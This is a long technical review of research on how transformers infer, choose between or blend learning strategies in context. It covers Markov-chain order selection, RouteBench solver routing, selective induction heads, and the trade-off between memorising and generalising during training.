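A sparse rule is a special case of a linear rule with twenty coefficients, so a network could treat every problem as dense without contradicting the examples. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, studied what networks do in such cases. Their main experiment used sequences of symbols from Markov chains. In a chain of order k, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the previous k symbols, so every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which only the most recent of the three symbols affects the probabilities.

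A transformer trained on an even mixture of order-1 and order-3 chains made predictions that matched different symbol counts from the prompt, depending on the order of the sequence. On order-3 sequences, its predictions matched counts of what had followed the last three symbols. On order-1 sequences, they matched counts of what had followed the last symbol alone, although counts based on three symbols would have converged on the same answer given enough data.

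Bayesian reasoning explains this preference without any explicit rule in favour of simplicity. For a sequence X of length T with V possible symbols, the log probability of the sequence under order s is approximately

log p(X | s) ≈ (fit of the best order-s chain) − ½ Vˢ(V − 1) log T.

The second term is a penalty that grows with the number of free probabilities in the chain, because a more complex class spreads its probability over many more possible sequences, leaving less for each. With three symbols and a sequence of length T = 300, the penalty is about 17 for order 1 and 154 for order 3. If the data come from an order-1 chain, both orders fit about equally well, so the smaller penalty strongly favors order 1. If they come from an order-3 chain, order 3's advantage in fit grows in proportion to T and eventually outweighs its larger penalty, which grows only with log T.

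Deora and colleagues found the same preference in regression, with rules that used either all twenty inputs or only the first ten. With fifteen examples, infinitely many rules using all the inputs fit perfectly, but a rule using only the first ten is extremely unlikely to fit unless the data came from such a rule. When one did fit, the network's predictions were much closer to the restricted solution.

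A transformer seems to prefer simple explanations only if its training included problems on which they were correct. When the researchers trained a transformer only on order-3 chains, it kept using order-3 statistics on order-1 sequences, as the Bayes predictor for that training data would.

They also tested GPT-4 on strings of bits. The examples in the prompt fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three particular bits", but the two rules gave different answers to the final question. GPT-4 mostly copied the first bit, but switched towards the majority rule when only that rule fitted the examples. This is weaker evidence because they didn't control GPT-4's training data, and copying a bit may be a more familiar operation than taking a majority.

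Results on orders absent from training were much like the result at four nonzero coefficients. The network trained on orders 1 and 3 used order-3 statistics on order-4 sequences, but did not clearly favor order-2 or order-3 statistics on order-2 sequences. The relative gap between the best-matching and second-best statistics was 0.11 on order-2 sequences, compared with 1.62 on order-1 and 1.07 on order-3 sequences. This may be partly because order-2 and order-3 statistics resemble each other on order-2 data.

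### Choosing is not composing

Testing a network on in-between problems may hide a more serious limit if a strategy it already knows works tolerably well on them. Yadlowsky and colleagues looked for this limit by training a network on two classes of one-input function that have little in common, straight lines through the origin and cosine waves. The network predicted well when the examples came from either class. When they came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, it predicted reasonably well only if one of the two dominated, and erratically if both contributed substantially.

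Neither a selector nor an ordinary blend would solve this problem, because the correct prediction adds the best-fitting line to the best-fitting wave. The inputs in the experiment are symmetric around zero, and a cosine has the same value at x and −x, so the line and the wave are uncorrelated. With enough examples, the best-fitting line therefore recovers the linear part of the sum, and the best-fitting wave recovers the rest. A selector would return only one part, and a blend with weights that sum to one would shrink at least one of them. Two coexisting circuits that each fitted their own part and added it to the output would get the answer right, so the failure is evidence against that simple arrangement. It doesn't rule out coexisting circuits in general, because both circuits' triggers might fail to respond to examples that their own class fits badly.

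The network also had trouble within a single class. The waves in training had an average frequency of 1, and the researchers estimated that only about 100 of a billion training prompts had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. Predictions stayed good for moderately rare frequencies but deteriorated sharply for rarer ones. A network that had learned a general method for fitting waves should not have failed this way.

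Later work on unfamiliar functions supports the view that networks draw on the kinds of function they already know. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on linear functions, quadratic functions, small neural networks, or all three, then tested them on four other kinds of function, including cubic functions and square roots. The transformer trained on all three did about as well as the best of those trained on only one, and no better, which suggests that it used the most suitable class it knew. In every case that was the class of small neural networks, the most flexible of the three.

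The specialists gave more specific evidence of the same behaviour. Least squares can make very large errors on a function of the wrong type when the number of examples equals the number of unknowns. When Wang and colleagues gave the linear specialist another class of function with twenty inputs, its error peaked at exactly twenty examples, evidently because it was still fitting a linear function.

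### Where the limits have moved

The failure on sums turns out to depend heavily on what training included. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained two networks on sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x, each multiplied by a random coefficient. One also trained on sin 3x, and the other on weighted sums of sin x and sin 2x instead, so that both saw five classes of function and the same amount of data. These are the mean squared errors after 31 to 40 examples:

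| Functions in the prompt | Trained on single functions only | Also trained on sums of sin x and sin 2x |
|---|---|---|
| One function (average of four) | 0.00002 | 0.00004 |
| sin x and cos x | 0.0017 | 0.0027 |
| sin x and cos 2x | 0.061 | 0.0002 |
| cos x and sin 2x | 0.047 | 0.0053 |
| All four | 0.184 | 0.0007 |

Neither network trained on the combinations in the table's last four rows, since the only sum in training was sin x with sin 2x. Across all six new combinations, adding that one sum to training reduced the average error from 0.051 to 0.0017. The second network seems to have learned something about adding functions that applied to other pairs and to all four functions at once. It still did much worse on new sums than on single functions.

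Products improved less. Training on one product reduced the average error about fourfold, and training on four reduced it further, though these averages include the products used in training. Zhang and colleagues describe compositions, in which one function's output becomes another's input, as significantly harder. The early limit therefore still holds for networks trained on no combinations of a given kind, but including a few in training can greatly reduce the error.

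Networks can also generalise beyond their training rules when a single general method covers the new ones. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) represented each linear rule by a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained networks on rules within a certain angle of a fixed direction and tested them on rules in other directions. When the angle was below about 120 degrees, the networks did well only on the kinds of rule they had trained on. Above that, they did about equally well in all directions, including those nearly opposite the centre of the training region. With noisy outputs, the threshold rose to about 135 degrees.

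This is less dramatic than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions, a region that extends 120 degrees from its centre contains about 94% of all directions, and one that extends 135 degrees contains more than 99%. Still, the missing rules were far from any in training, and the Bayes predictor for the training distribution would fail on them because it gives them zero probability. The networks did better by departing from that predictor. Goddard and colleagues found that those above the threshold performed much like ordinary least squares, which works for any direction. Those below it did better than least squares on familiar rules when examples were few, so specialising had a benefit as well as a cost. (Networks that had trained on too few distinct rules did badly even on new rules from the training region.)

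Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, report a related result for linear rules confined to low-dimensional subspaces. A transformer trained on several subspaces could handle unseen ones between them, but one trained on a single subspace could not. In both studies the new problems were still linear, so the network needed no new kind of strategy. This is probably why these networks generalised where the one trained on lines and waves failed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), however, says that interpolation between families of tasks is not automatic and that selection may be narrow.

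Pretraining on large amounts of text doesn't remove the limit by itself. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 to fit functions, and it failed on compositions unless its fine-tuning data contained some. Wang and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter version examples of sentences labeled with meaningless strings. The sentences could be classified by sentiment, type or location, and with more examples the model used the right criterion more often. But when the labels came from a random linear function of the model's own word vectors, its accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels, although a small transformer trained on that task could solve it. The language model could evidently pick out a familiar distinction from examples much more easily than it could learn an unfamiliar one, at least when it had to answer without intermediate reasoning.

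## Is there a variable inside small networks that does the choosing?

Some researchers have looked directly for a variable that chooses the strategy by training small networks on mixed problems, then reading and altering their internal states. The most thorough attempt uses RouteBench, a set of regression problems that Zhang and Ma built to test whether a transformer identifies which method suits a problem and then applies it.

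### Four solvers and six regimes

Each prompt in the main benchmark contains 32 examples with 24 inputs each, followed by a new case whose output the network must predict. Zhang and Ma compare the network with four standard solvers: ridge, the lasso, Huber regression and k-nearest neighbours. Like ridge and the lasso, Huber regression fits a linear rule, but it penalises large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square, which limits the influence of a few extreme outputs. K-nearest neighbours predicts from the examples most similar to the new case, without fitting an overall rule.

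The problems come in three contrasts, each with two equally common regimes. A different solver does best in each regime. The table gives the two relevant solvers' errors, relative to the scale of the outputs.

| Contrast | Regime | Best solver | Other solver in the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | Sparse (2 to 4 nonzero) | Lasso, 0.149 | Ridge, 0.375 |
| Coefficients | Dense | Ridge, 0.149 | Lasso, 0.333 |
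| Noise | Clean | Ridge, 0.156 | Huber, 0.182 |
| Noise | Heavy-tailed, with outliers | Huber, 0.162 | Ridge, 0.315 |
| Shape of the rule | One linear rule everywhere | Ridge, 0.164 | Nearest neighbours, 0.246 |
| Shape of the rule | Different slopes in different clusters | Nearest neighbours, 0.151 | Ridge, 0.274 |

Zhang and Ma trained transformers with 44, 89, 167, 306 and 612 million weights from scratch to predict the next token, without indicating which regime or solver applied. They randomized the separators and the number of decimal places independently of the regime, so that a prompt's formatting would not reveal the regime.

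A network's "route" on a prompt is inferred from its answer. If f is the network's prediction and A₁ to A₄ are the solvers' predictions, the route is the solver k for which |f − Aₖ| is smallest. The route counts as meaningful only if it changes when the regime changes but the format doesn't, and stays the same when only the format changes. Editing the network's internal state should also be able to change the route without making the answer much worse.

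### What the 306-million-weight network did

Zhang and Ma measure accuracy by how much of the gap the network closes between a fixed solver and an oracle that always applies the solver suited to the regime.

gap closed = (error of best fixed solver − error of network) / (error of best fixed solver − error of oracle)

Ridge was the best fixed solver, with an average error of 0.239. The oracle's error was 0.150 and the 306-million-weight network's was 0.167, so the network closed 80.9% of the gap between ridge and the oracle. Its route F1 was 84.1. This score combines precision and recall for each solver, and equals 100 if the route always matches the regime's best solver.

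The route stayed the same in 94.8% of prompt pairs that differed only in presentation, and changed as expected in 85.9% of pairs with different regimes. Route F1 fell only to 79.7 when the problems appeared in paraphrased natural language, and to 76.8 when all four solvers competed at once.

Probes could predict the best solver from the network's middle layers, with a peak AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Probes for the answer itself peaked in later layers, at only 0.73. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.51, and one trained to identify the prompt's format scored 0.56, so the main result doesn't seem to come from overfitting or the format.

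Zhang and Ma then tested whether the network uses this information. They took pairs of prompts in the same format but with different best solvers. At the layer where the probe worked best, they copied one prompt's residual stream into the run on the other, but only along the directions associated with the route. In 73.8% of cases, the answer was then closest to that of the solver suited to the prompt copied from, while a score for answer quality stayed at 96.7% of its original level. Copying from a random prompt had this effect in 18.7% of cases, and copying from a prompt with the same route in 13.2%. In the 167-million-weight network, copying worked best in the residual stream at layer 9, where it switched the route in 69.1% of cases. By layer 12, it did so in 48.3%.

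This is much better evidence than accuracy alone, because it shows that something in the middle layers both reflects the regime and influences the answer. Zhang and Ma call it a route-like variable and say they haven't established a discrete router. There doesn't seem to be an independent replication or published critique of RouteBench yet, so the case depends on the paper's own numbers.

### A stricter baseline

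The 80.9% figure compares the network with ridge, used as a fixed solver across all three contrasts. That is a rather weak baseline, because ridge is not the best choice for any contrast as a whole. The lasso has an average error of 0.241 on the coefficient contrast, Huber regression 0.207 on the noise contrast, and nearest neighbours 0.198 on the shape contrast, for an overall average of 0.215. A network that could tell the contrasts apart could reach that level without responding to the regime.

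The last column below shows how much of the remaining gap each method closes, calculated from the errors that Zhang and Ma report.

| Method | Error | Route F1 | Gap closed, one solver throughout | Gap closed, best solver for each contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-dependent blend | 0.184 | 72.8 | 61.8% | 48% |
| Gumbel router | 0.176 | 77.9 | 70.8% | 60% |
| Transformer, 89 million weights | 0.214 | 63.2 | 28.1% | 2% |
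| Transformer, 167 million | 0.182 | 77.6 | 64.0% | 51% |
| Transformer, 306 million | 0.167 | 84.1 | 80.9% | 74% |
| Transformer, 612 million | 0.162 | 85.8 | 86.5% | 82% |

The large networks still do well by this standard, so they must be responding to the regime in some way. The 89-million-weight network barely beats the stricter baseline, and the 44-million-weight network, with an error of 0.234, does worse than the baseline.

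### Could the network be blending?

The blend and the Gumbel router are the main alternatives to the transformer. The blend weights the four solvers based on a summary of the problem. The Gumbel router picks a single solver, using a technique that lets ordinary training adjust a discrete choice. Zhang and Ma trained both without regime labels, and the two largest transformers outperformed both on every measure in the main comparison.

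The transformers may still have been blending, because a blend can only be as good as its information about the regime. Zhang and Ma also trained routers on different kinds of information. Route F1 was 66.4 for a router given only the solvers' outputs, 74.6 for one also given statistics of the examples, and 87.5 for one given hand-computed statistics chosen to reveal the regime. The last router scored higher than any of the transformers. So the learned blend may have lost because it recognised regimes poorly rather than because it averaged. A transformer also isn't limited to the outputs of these four solvers.

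The definition of a route also hides blending. A network that outputs 0.6A + 0.4B counts as having chosen A, because its output is closer to A than to B. Zhang and Ma varied the sparsity of the rule continuously and found that the 167-million-weight network's behaviour moved smoothly towards the lasso. Either a blend with gradually changing weights or a selector that makes more mistakes near the boundary would produce that pattern. As with Yadlowsky and colleagues' rules of intermediate sparsity, the distances between the network's answers and each solver's would help to distinguish these explanations.

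Problems with few examples would be the best test of whether a network blends strategies or selects one, because an ideal blend resembles a selector once the evidence is strong. In a three-family experiment in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, a transformer identified the right family of regression problem after only a few examples, although noise slowed it down. The 306-million-weight network's route F1 was 76.4 with eight examples, so it was probably less certain in that case, but Zhang and Ma don't report how far its answers were from each solver's.

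### A decision or a statistic?

The regime determines the best solver within each contrast, so a probe trained to predict the best solver may only be detecting whether the data are sparse or the noise is heavy-tailed. Prompts on which the network's route did not match the regime could help distinguish a choice of solver from a property of the data. If the internal state tracked the route on those prompts, it would look more like a decision.

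The patches are ambiguous in a similar way. Copying a state from a prompt with heavy-tailed noise might raise the network's estimate of how unreliable the outputs are. A single procedure could then give outliers less influence, which would bring its answer closer to Huber regression without any switch between methods. Networks do represent quantities of this kind. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong et al. (2026) found that on tasks that depend on a hidden number, the geometry of low-dimensional subspaces reflected that number. A single mechanism can also serve several contexts. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes 45 transformers with 4,051 weights each that learned sequences from contexts with different probabilities, and attributes their success to a mechanism that did not vary with the context.

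Another problem is that the patch raises the error much less than it should if it makes the network apply the wrong solver. According to the first table, using the other solver in a contrast raises the error by about 0.13 on average. Switching 73.8% of the answers should then raise it by roughly 0.1, but the reported rise was 0.012. Zhang and Ma treat this small loss of quality as support for their interpretation, but it is arguably evidence against a selector, because a successful patch in the gated toy network produced strategy B's answer to a problem that called for A.

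Zhang and Ma found that patches changed an answer's route more often when its margin was large. The margin is the difference between the answer's distances to the nearest and second-nearest solver. Routes flipped for 85.9% of prompts in the quarter with the largest margins and 51.2% in the quarter with the smallest. This doesn't fit well with the natural explanation that many answers were already near the midpoint between two solvers, where a small change is enough to switch labels. A patch has to move the answer by at least half the margin to change its route, so patches should fail more often when the margin is large. Answer quality was still 95.4% in the large-margin group, and it is difficult to see how an answer could move that far from a good solver's prediction and remain about as accurate. Measuring the distance between each patched answer and the target solver's prediction would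 help to resolve this.

Some other figures in the paper also don't fit together:

- A fixed solver's answer is always closest to itself, so its route should never change. The paper reports that ridge's route changed as expected in 43.5% of regime swaps, and that it stayed the same in only 74.1% of format changes.
- The oracle should have the same error as the best solver in every regime, because it simply runs that solver. Its reported error is higher in three of the six regimes and lower in the other three.
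- Huber regression's errors in the two noise regimes average 0.172, but the main results give 0.207. If 0.172 is right, always using Huber would be as good on the noise contrast as the 306-million-weight network, whose error there is 0.173. That network's share of the stricter gap would also fall from 74% to about 68%.
- The networks have a context of 1,024 tokens, yet one experiment uses 64 examples. Such a prompt contains 1,624 numbers, which would not fit even at one token per number.

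These may be reporting errors that don't affect the main result, but they are a reason to treat the exact percentages as approximate, at least until someone repeats the experiment.

Zhang and Ma also trained mixture-of-experts transformers, which have a built-in router that sends each token to one or more of several small sub-networks, called experts. The version with one expert per token, matched in nominal scale to the 306-million-weight network, reached a route F1 of 85.2, against 84.1 for the ordinary transformer. For 76.9% of prompts, the best solver was also the most common best solver among the prompts sent to the same expert. Assigning prompts at random would give about 50%, because ridge is the best solver in half of the regimes. So the network didn't use its router purely to choose between these solvers.

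### A circuit that selects which symbol to copy

RouteBench starts from behaviour and looks for a variable behind it. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) instead specifies a full mechanism and checks whether training produces it, using a problem simple enough to solve with three layers of attention and no MLPs.

An ordinary induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. D'Angelo and colleagues used sequences in which each symbol depends on a single earlier symbol, for example one, two or three places back. This distance, called the lag, is fixed within a sequence but varies between sequences, and the network has to infer it. The probabilities linking each symbol to the one it depends on are the same in every sequence, so the network can store them in its weights.

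Suppose B usually follows A in this table of probabilities. If B keeps appearing two places after A, the lag is probably two. The hand-built transformer calculates the lag this way, with one step per layer.

1. The first layer scores each candidate lag at every position. It looks one, two and three places back and divides its attention in proportion to how probable the current symbol would be after each of those symbols. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the attention weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Each token carries a label for its position, so the output records which lag earned which score.
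2. The second layer gathers the scores from the whole sequence. Scores for different lags at neighbouring positions would occupy the same slot and become mixed up, so each attention head reads only every third position. Three heads with different starting points cover the entire sequence.
3. The third layer compares the average scores. To predict the next symbol, it attends to the current symbol if the lag is one, the symbol before that if the lag is two, and so on. It copies what it finds, and the output layer looks up what is likely to follow that symbol.

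If p̄ₖ is the average score for lag k, the attention that the third layer gives to the corresponding symbol is

wₖ = exp(βp̄ₖ) / Σₘ exp(βp̄ₘ),

where β controls how sharply the layer distinguishes between scores. Take average scores of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. With β = 5, the weights are about 54%, 26% and 20%, and the circuit is a blend. With β = 100, the value in the hand-built network, the first lag has over three million times the weight of the second, and the circuit is in effect a selector. The same wiring can do either, depending on one number.

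When D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers on the task, the networks learned large values of β that concentrated attention on one symbol. They performed as well as the hand-built network, which matched the standard statistical method of choosing the most likely lag. The attention patterns in the first and third layers were nearly identical to the hand-built ones. The second layer differed somewhat, probably because there are many ways to gather the scores. Two-layer transformers failed with every arrangement of heads the researchers tried, and using more than three layers did not improve performance.

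With only one head in the second layer, the trained networks did better than the corresponding hand-built network, but the researchers couldn't interpret how. When there were only two possible lags, the networks' performance on short sequences was closer to the Bayesian blend than to a hard choice, so they may spread their attention when they have little evidence. The method works only if the true lag has the highest expected score, which D'Angelo and colleagues proved for two lags and some other special cases but otherwise checked numerically.

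*Learning Source Structure* (2026) reviews this research and treats lag selection as a case where researchers have located an explicit circuit. That seems fair, and this is the clearest example so far of a selector in a trained transformer. The third layer divides its attention among all the candidate lags depending on the input, and the resulting weights determine which symbol the network copies. Raising one lag's score lowers the weights of the others. However, the evidence is a close match in attention patterns and performance, not an intervention. A more direct test would change one lag's score in a trained network and check whether the third layer copies from a different position.

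### Attending to one feature on cue

Neuroscientists have studied a related kind of selection for longer, using recurrent networks. These networks process input over time and feed their activity back into themselves, which makes them useful models of brain circuits. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes the classic task, in which monkeys watched a cloud of coloured dots and judged either the dots' colour or their direction of motion, depending on a cue. The network version receives one number for motion, one for colour, and two more that indicate which of the first two is relevant. It must output +1 or −1 to match the sign of the relevant number.

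The cue specifies which feature to use, so the network doesn't have to infer a regime. Researchers want to know where the cue takes effect. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) examined this in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, using a version of the task designed for rats. The rats heard a series of pulses and judged either which side most of them came from or whether most were high or low in pitch.

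Networks that solve such tasks accumulate evidence along one direction of their activity. A push in that direction persists, while the effects of other pushes fade. How much of an input the network accumulates depends on the overlap I · s between the input's representation I and a "selection vector" s. The cue has to make this overlap large for the relevant feature and small for the irrelevant one. Zhang and colleagues split the difference between the two contexts into two parts:

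Δ(I · s) = ΔI · s̄ + Ī · Δs,

where Δ is the change between contexts and a bar marks the average over them. The first term is input modulation, in which the cue changes how the network represents the feature. The second is selection-vector modulation, in which the cue changes what the network accumulates.

For example, suppose s is (1, 0) in both contexts, while the location of the sound enters as (1, 0) when it matters and as (0, 1) when it doesn't. The overlap falls from 1 to 0, and the first term accounts for the whole drop. If the location always enters as (1, 0) and s changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the overlap falls by the same amount, but the second term accounts for the whole drop.

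Neither mechanism requires changing the weights. A neuron responds strongly to a small extra input when it is on the steep part of its response curve and hardly at all when it is on the flat part. The cue shifts neurons between these parts, which changes how much of each feature gets through.

The structure of the connections limits which mechanism a network can use. Zhang and colleagues write the matrix of connections as a sum of simple components, the number of which is the matrix's rank. Each component computes one weighted sum of the neurons' activity and feeds it back in one fixed pattern. Networks with a single component could solve the task, but only by input modulation, because their selection vector was the same in both contexts. Pagan and colleagues had already proved that this must be so. Zhang and colleagues then built a three-component network by hand that uses only selection-vector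 modulation. In that network, evidence about each feature first changes an intermediate variable, and the cue controls how strongly this variable influences the decision.

Recordings of activity may not reveal which mechanism a network uses. Zhang and colleagues proposed an index based on how many dimensions the activity occupies, and it correlated well with the amount of selection-vector modulation in networks trained on the task. A reviewer pointed out that activity unrelated to the task would distort the index. When Zhang and colleagues added such activity to their trained networks, the correlation disappeared. They also constructed two networks, one using only input modulation and the other only selection-vector modulation, whose activity was theoretically identical, so no measure of activity alone could distinguish them.

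The distinction depends partly on the mathematical description. *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks* (2023) points out that researchers can describe a neuron's state either by its total input or by its output after the response curve is applied. Input modulation is visible only in the description by outputs. In the other description the input is the same in every context, so by the equation above, all of the change must appear in the selection vector. The same network can therefore be classified either way, although its behaviour under interventions stays the same.

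### Choosing an input and choosing an algorithm

In both the recurrent networks and the selective induction head, the selector determines which data a fixed procedure receives. Whichever mechanism the recurrent networks use to select a feature, they then add up the evidence from that feature and output the sign of the total. If A is this procedure, the network computes A(motion) in one context and A(colour) in the other. The selective induction head copies from one position or another, then uses the same table of probabilities in either case.

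Choosing between ridge and the lasso is more demanding. Both methods receive the same examples but process them differently. A network that chooses between them must contain both procedures, or at least the parts that differ, as well as a selector. It must also recognise the regime from indirect signs, such as how well a few coefficients fit the data, whereas the recurrent networks receive an explicit cue.

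The simpler kind of selection could still be a component of the more demanding kind. If a network ran both ridge and the lasso in its early layers and stored the two predictions separately, an attention head that copied one prediction or the other would be choosing between algorithms. The selective induction head shows that training can produce the last step of this design. RouteBench comes closest to testing all of it, but its solvers exist only outside the network, as standards for comparison. Zhang and Ma didn't look for the intermediate steps of the lasso or Huber regression in the network's layers, so it is hard to say what the variable they found selects between.

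## Why does training produce one strategy, several, or a choice between them?

A network can only choose between strategies that training has put into its weights. Researchers often train a network on a task that two strategies can solve and track which one its predictions resemble during training, to identify the strategies it has learned.

### Two ways to predict the next ball

The simplest such task, from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), involves drawing coloured balls from urns. Suppose a network trains on two urns, one with 80% red balls and 20% blue, the other with 20% red and 80% blue. Each training sequence comes from one urn, and the network has to predict each ball's colour from the balls before it.

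A memorising predictor stores the training urns and uses the balls drawn so far to infer which urn they came from. In Bayesian terms, its prior covers only the tasks seen in training. Suppose the first four balls are three reds and a blue, in some order. The mostly red urn produces that sequence with probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024, and the mostly blue urn with probability 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064. The mostly red urn is therefore 16 times as likely, so its probability is 94.1%. The predicted chance that the next ball is red is 0.941 × 0.8 + 0.059 × 0.2, or 76.5%.

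A generalising predictor has a prior over the whole distribution that the training urns came from. Wurgaft and colleagues drew their urns so that every mix of colours was equally likely. In that case, after n balls of which nₖ have colour k, the best estimate of the chance that the next ball has colour k is

(nₖ + 1) / (n + m),

where m is the number of colours. After three reds and a blue, the chance of red is 4/6, or 66.7%.

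If the balls come from the mostly red urn, the memorising predictor is closer to the truth. With a new urn that is 60% red, it does much worse. After 60 reds in 100 balls, the generalising predictor gives 61/102, or 59.8%. The memorising predictor by then assigns nearly all its probability to the 80% urn, so it gives about 80%, and more balls will not correct it.

Both predictors learn in context, since both use the sequence to improve their predictions. Each is also the Bayes predictor for its own prior. But only the memorising predictor minimises the expected error on the training urns, so it is puzzling that a network trained only on those urns ever generalises.

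### When networks memorise and when they generalise

The number of training tasks strongly affects which strategy a network learns. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a fixed set of linear rules with eight coefficients each. Here the memorising predictor averages the training rules, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better, and the generalising predictor is ridge regression. The networks matched the memorising predictor with up to about 64 rules, then moved towards ridge regression as the number of rules grew. Eventually they did about as well as ridge regression on new rules, while the memorising predictor still did much worse.

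Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Just below it, more training on the same rules made the networks behave less like ridge regression. Above it, more training made them behave more like ridge regression, even though this kept their training loss higher than it could have been. The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the number of coefficients, whereas the number of rules needed to cover the space of possible rules grows exponentially. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made performance worse. Adding layers to a small network raised the threshold, presumably because a larger network can memorise more.

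Wurgaft and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the urn task, in linear regression and in a classification task. In the last of these, the network sees a list of noisy items with labels and then a noisy version of one of those items. A memorising predictor recalls the item's label from training, and a generalising one copies the label from the list. They trained networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks and measured at many points in training

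relative distance = ½ × [1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)],

where d measures how much two sets of predictions differ, h stands for the network, and M and G for the memorising and generalising predictors. The result is 0 if the network matches G and 1 if it matches M.

In all three settings, plotting this distance against the number of tasks and training steps shows two regions. Networks trained on few tasks memorise, and those trained on many generalise. Networks trained on an intermediate number first generalise, then lose that ability and memorise, which researchers call "transience".

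### A trade-off between loss and complexity

To explain the map, Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as if it were a Bayesian comparison of two hypotheses, M and G. The logarithm of the odds in favour of M, after N training steps on D tasks, is

η(N, D) = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β.

The first term is the evidence from the training data. ΔL(D) is G's average loss on the training tasks minus M's, so it measures how much better M fits them. The factor γN^(1−α) accounts for networks learning less from each example as training goes on, whereas an ideal Bayesian would count every example in full. If α were 0.5, four times as much training would only double the evidence.

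The second term penalizes complexity. K is the length of the shortest program that carries out a predictor, and ΔK(D)^β is shorthand for log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β). Nobody can compute this length exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed each predictor's code and stored data with four standard programs and took the smallest result. M is longer because it includes a table of all the training tasks. The exponent β determines how heavily the extra length counts.

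The formula gives M a weight of σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η)), which is 50% when η = 0 and 88% when η = 2. The predicted output of the network is then

σ(η) × (M's prediction) + (1 − σ(η)) × (G's prediction).

Early in training there is little evidence, so the simpler G dominates. The evidence for M grows with further training and eventually outweighs the penalty. Adding tasks delays this in two ways: it lengthens M's table, and it reduces M's advantage, because a large collection of urns resembles the distribution it came from. Setting η to zero gives the point at which M overtakes G:

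N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γ ΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 0.5, doubling the fraction in brackets would quadruple the training needed. In the urn task, the crossover time did grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, although the last two measured points deviated from the predicted curve.

The formula fits very well for one with only three free parameters, α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted these on 80% of the combinations of training time and task number, and tested the formula on the rest. One set of values covered every stage of 11 training runs. Across 72 maps, which varied network width, prompt length and task dimension, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs in regression. The rank correlation averaged 0.97 in the urn task, and agreement averaged 0.92 in classification. These results leave out the earliest part of training, when neither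 predictor describes the network.

The weakest part is probably the measure of complexity, since a predictor with short Python code may not be easy for a transformer to learn. The fitted β partly compensates for this mismatch. β falls as networks get wider, which fits the finding that wider networks memorise more.

The formula also conflicts with a claim by Raventós and colleagues. It implies that more training always favours M as long as M has the lower training loss, and Wurgaft and colleagues saw urn networks drift slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. Raventós and colleagues saw no such drift above their threshold, even when they trained small networks four times as long. Both groups could be right about their own runs, because the crossover time can become practically infinite as ΔL approaches zero, and a network that is still learning ridge will become more like ridge for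 a while even if it later drifts towards memorising.

Raventós and colleagues reply that, with fewer rules, the training time at which a network came closest to ridge grew roughly with the square root of the number of rules. By that trend, networks with more rules should have turned away from ridge before training ended, but they did not. However, the formula gives no reason to expect a single trend over the whole range, so the threshold could still be either a real boundary or only a very long delay.

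### An average is not a pair of modules

More than two strategies can compete during training. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from between 4 and 2,048 Markov chains, each with ten states. A network could use either how often each state occurs or which state tends to follow which. With either statistic, it could compare the sequence with the chains it had trained on (retrieval, a memorising strategy) or predict directly from the statistic (inference, a generalising strategy), which gives four strategies in total.

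Park and colleagues used one test for each distinction. To detect whether a network uses the order of states, they shuffled the sequence. Shuffling destroys information about which state follows which but preserves how often each state appears, so it only worsens the predictions of a network that uses the order. To detect retrieval, they gave networks sequences from a new chain and checked whether the predictions were closer to the training chains than to a random set of other chains. They used the two tests to divide the training conditions into four regions, one for each strategy.

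They also fitted each network's output as a weighted average of the four strategies, again almost perfectly. With 64 training chains, the largest weight moved from inference based on frequencies to inference based on transitions, and after about 1,000 steps it began to shift towards retrieval based on transitions. Performance on new chains improved and then declined, while performance on the training chains changed smoothly. When the network's vectors were four times as long, transition-based inference needed 16 times as many chains to appear, or 1,024. When the chains had two states instead of ten, transition-based inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains, because such chains are easy to memorise.

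Park and colleagues fitted new weights for every network and stage of training, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues' formula derives the weights from three numbers. Yet neither result shows that a network contains separate modules whose outputs it averages. This is easiest to see in regression, where both predictors multiply the new input x by a list of coefficients:

σ(w_M · x) + (1 − σ)(w_G · x) = (σw_M + (1 − σ)w_G) · x.

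A network that computed only the single list on the right would give exactly the same answers. Wurgaft and colleagues say they don't offer an account of the mechanism. Park and colleagues could reconstruct the training chains from MLP neurons when retrieval dominated, but not when transition-based inference did, which suggests that the network had stored the chains only in the first case. They call this evidence preliminary, and it leaves open how the strategies combine.

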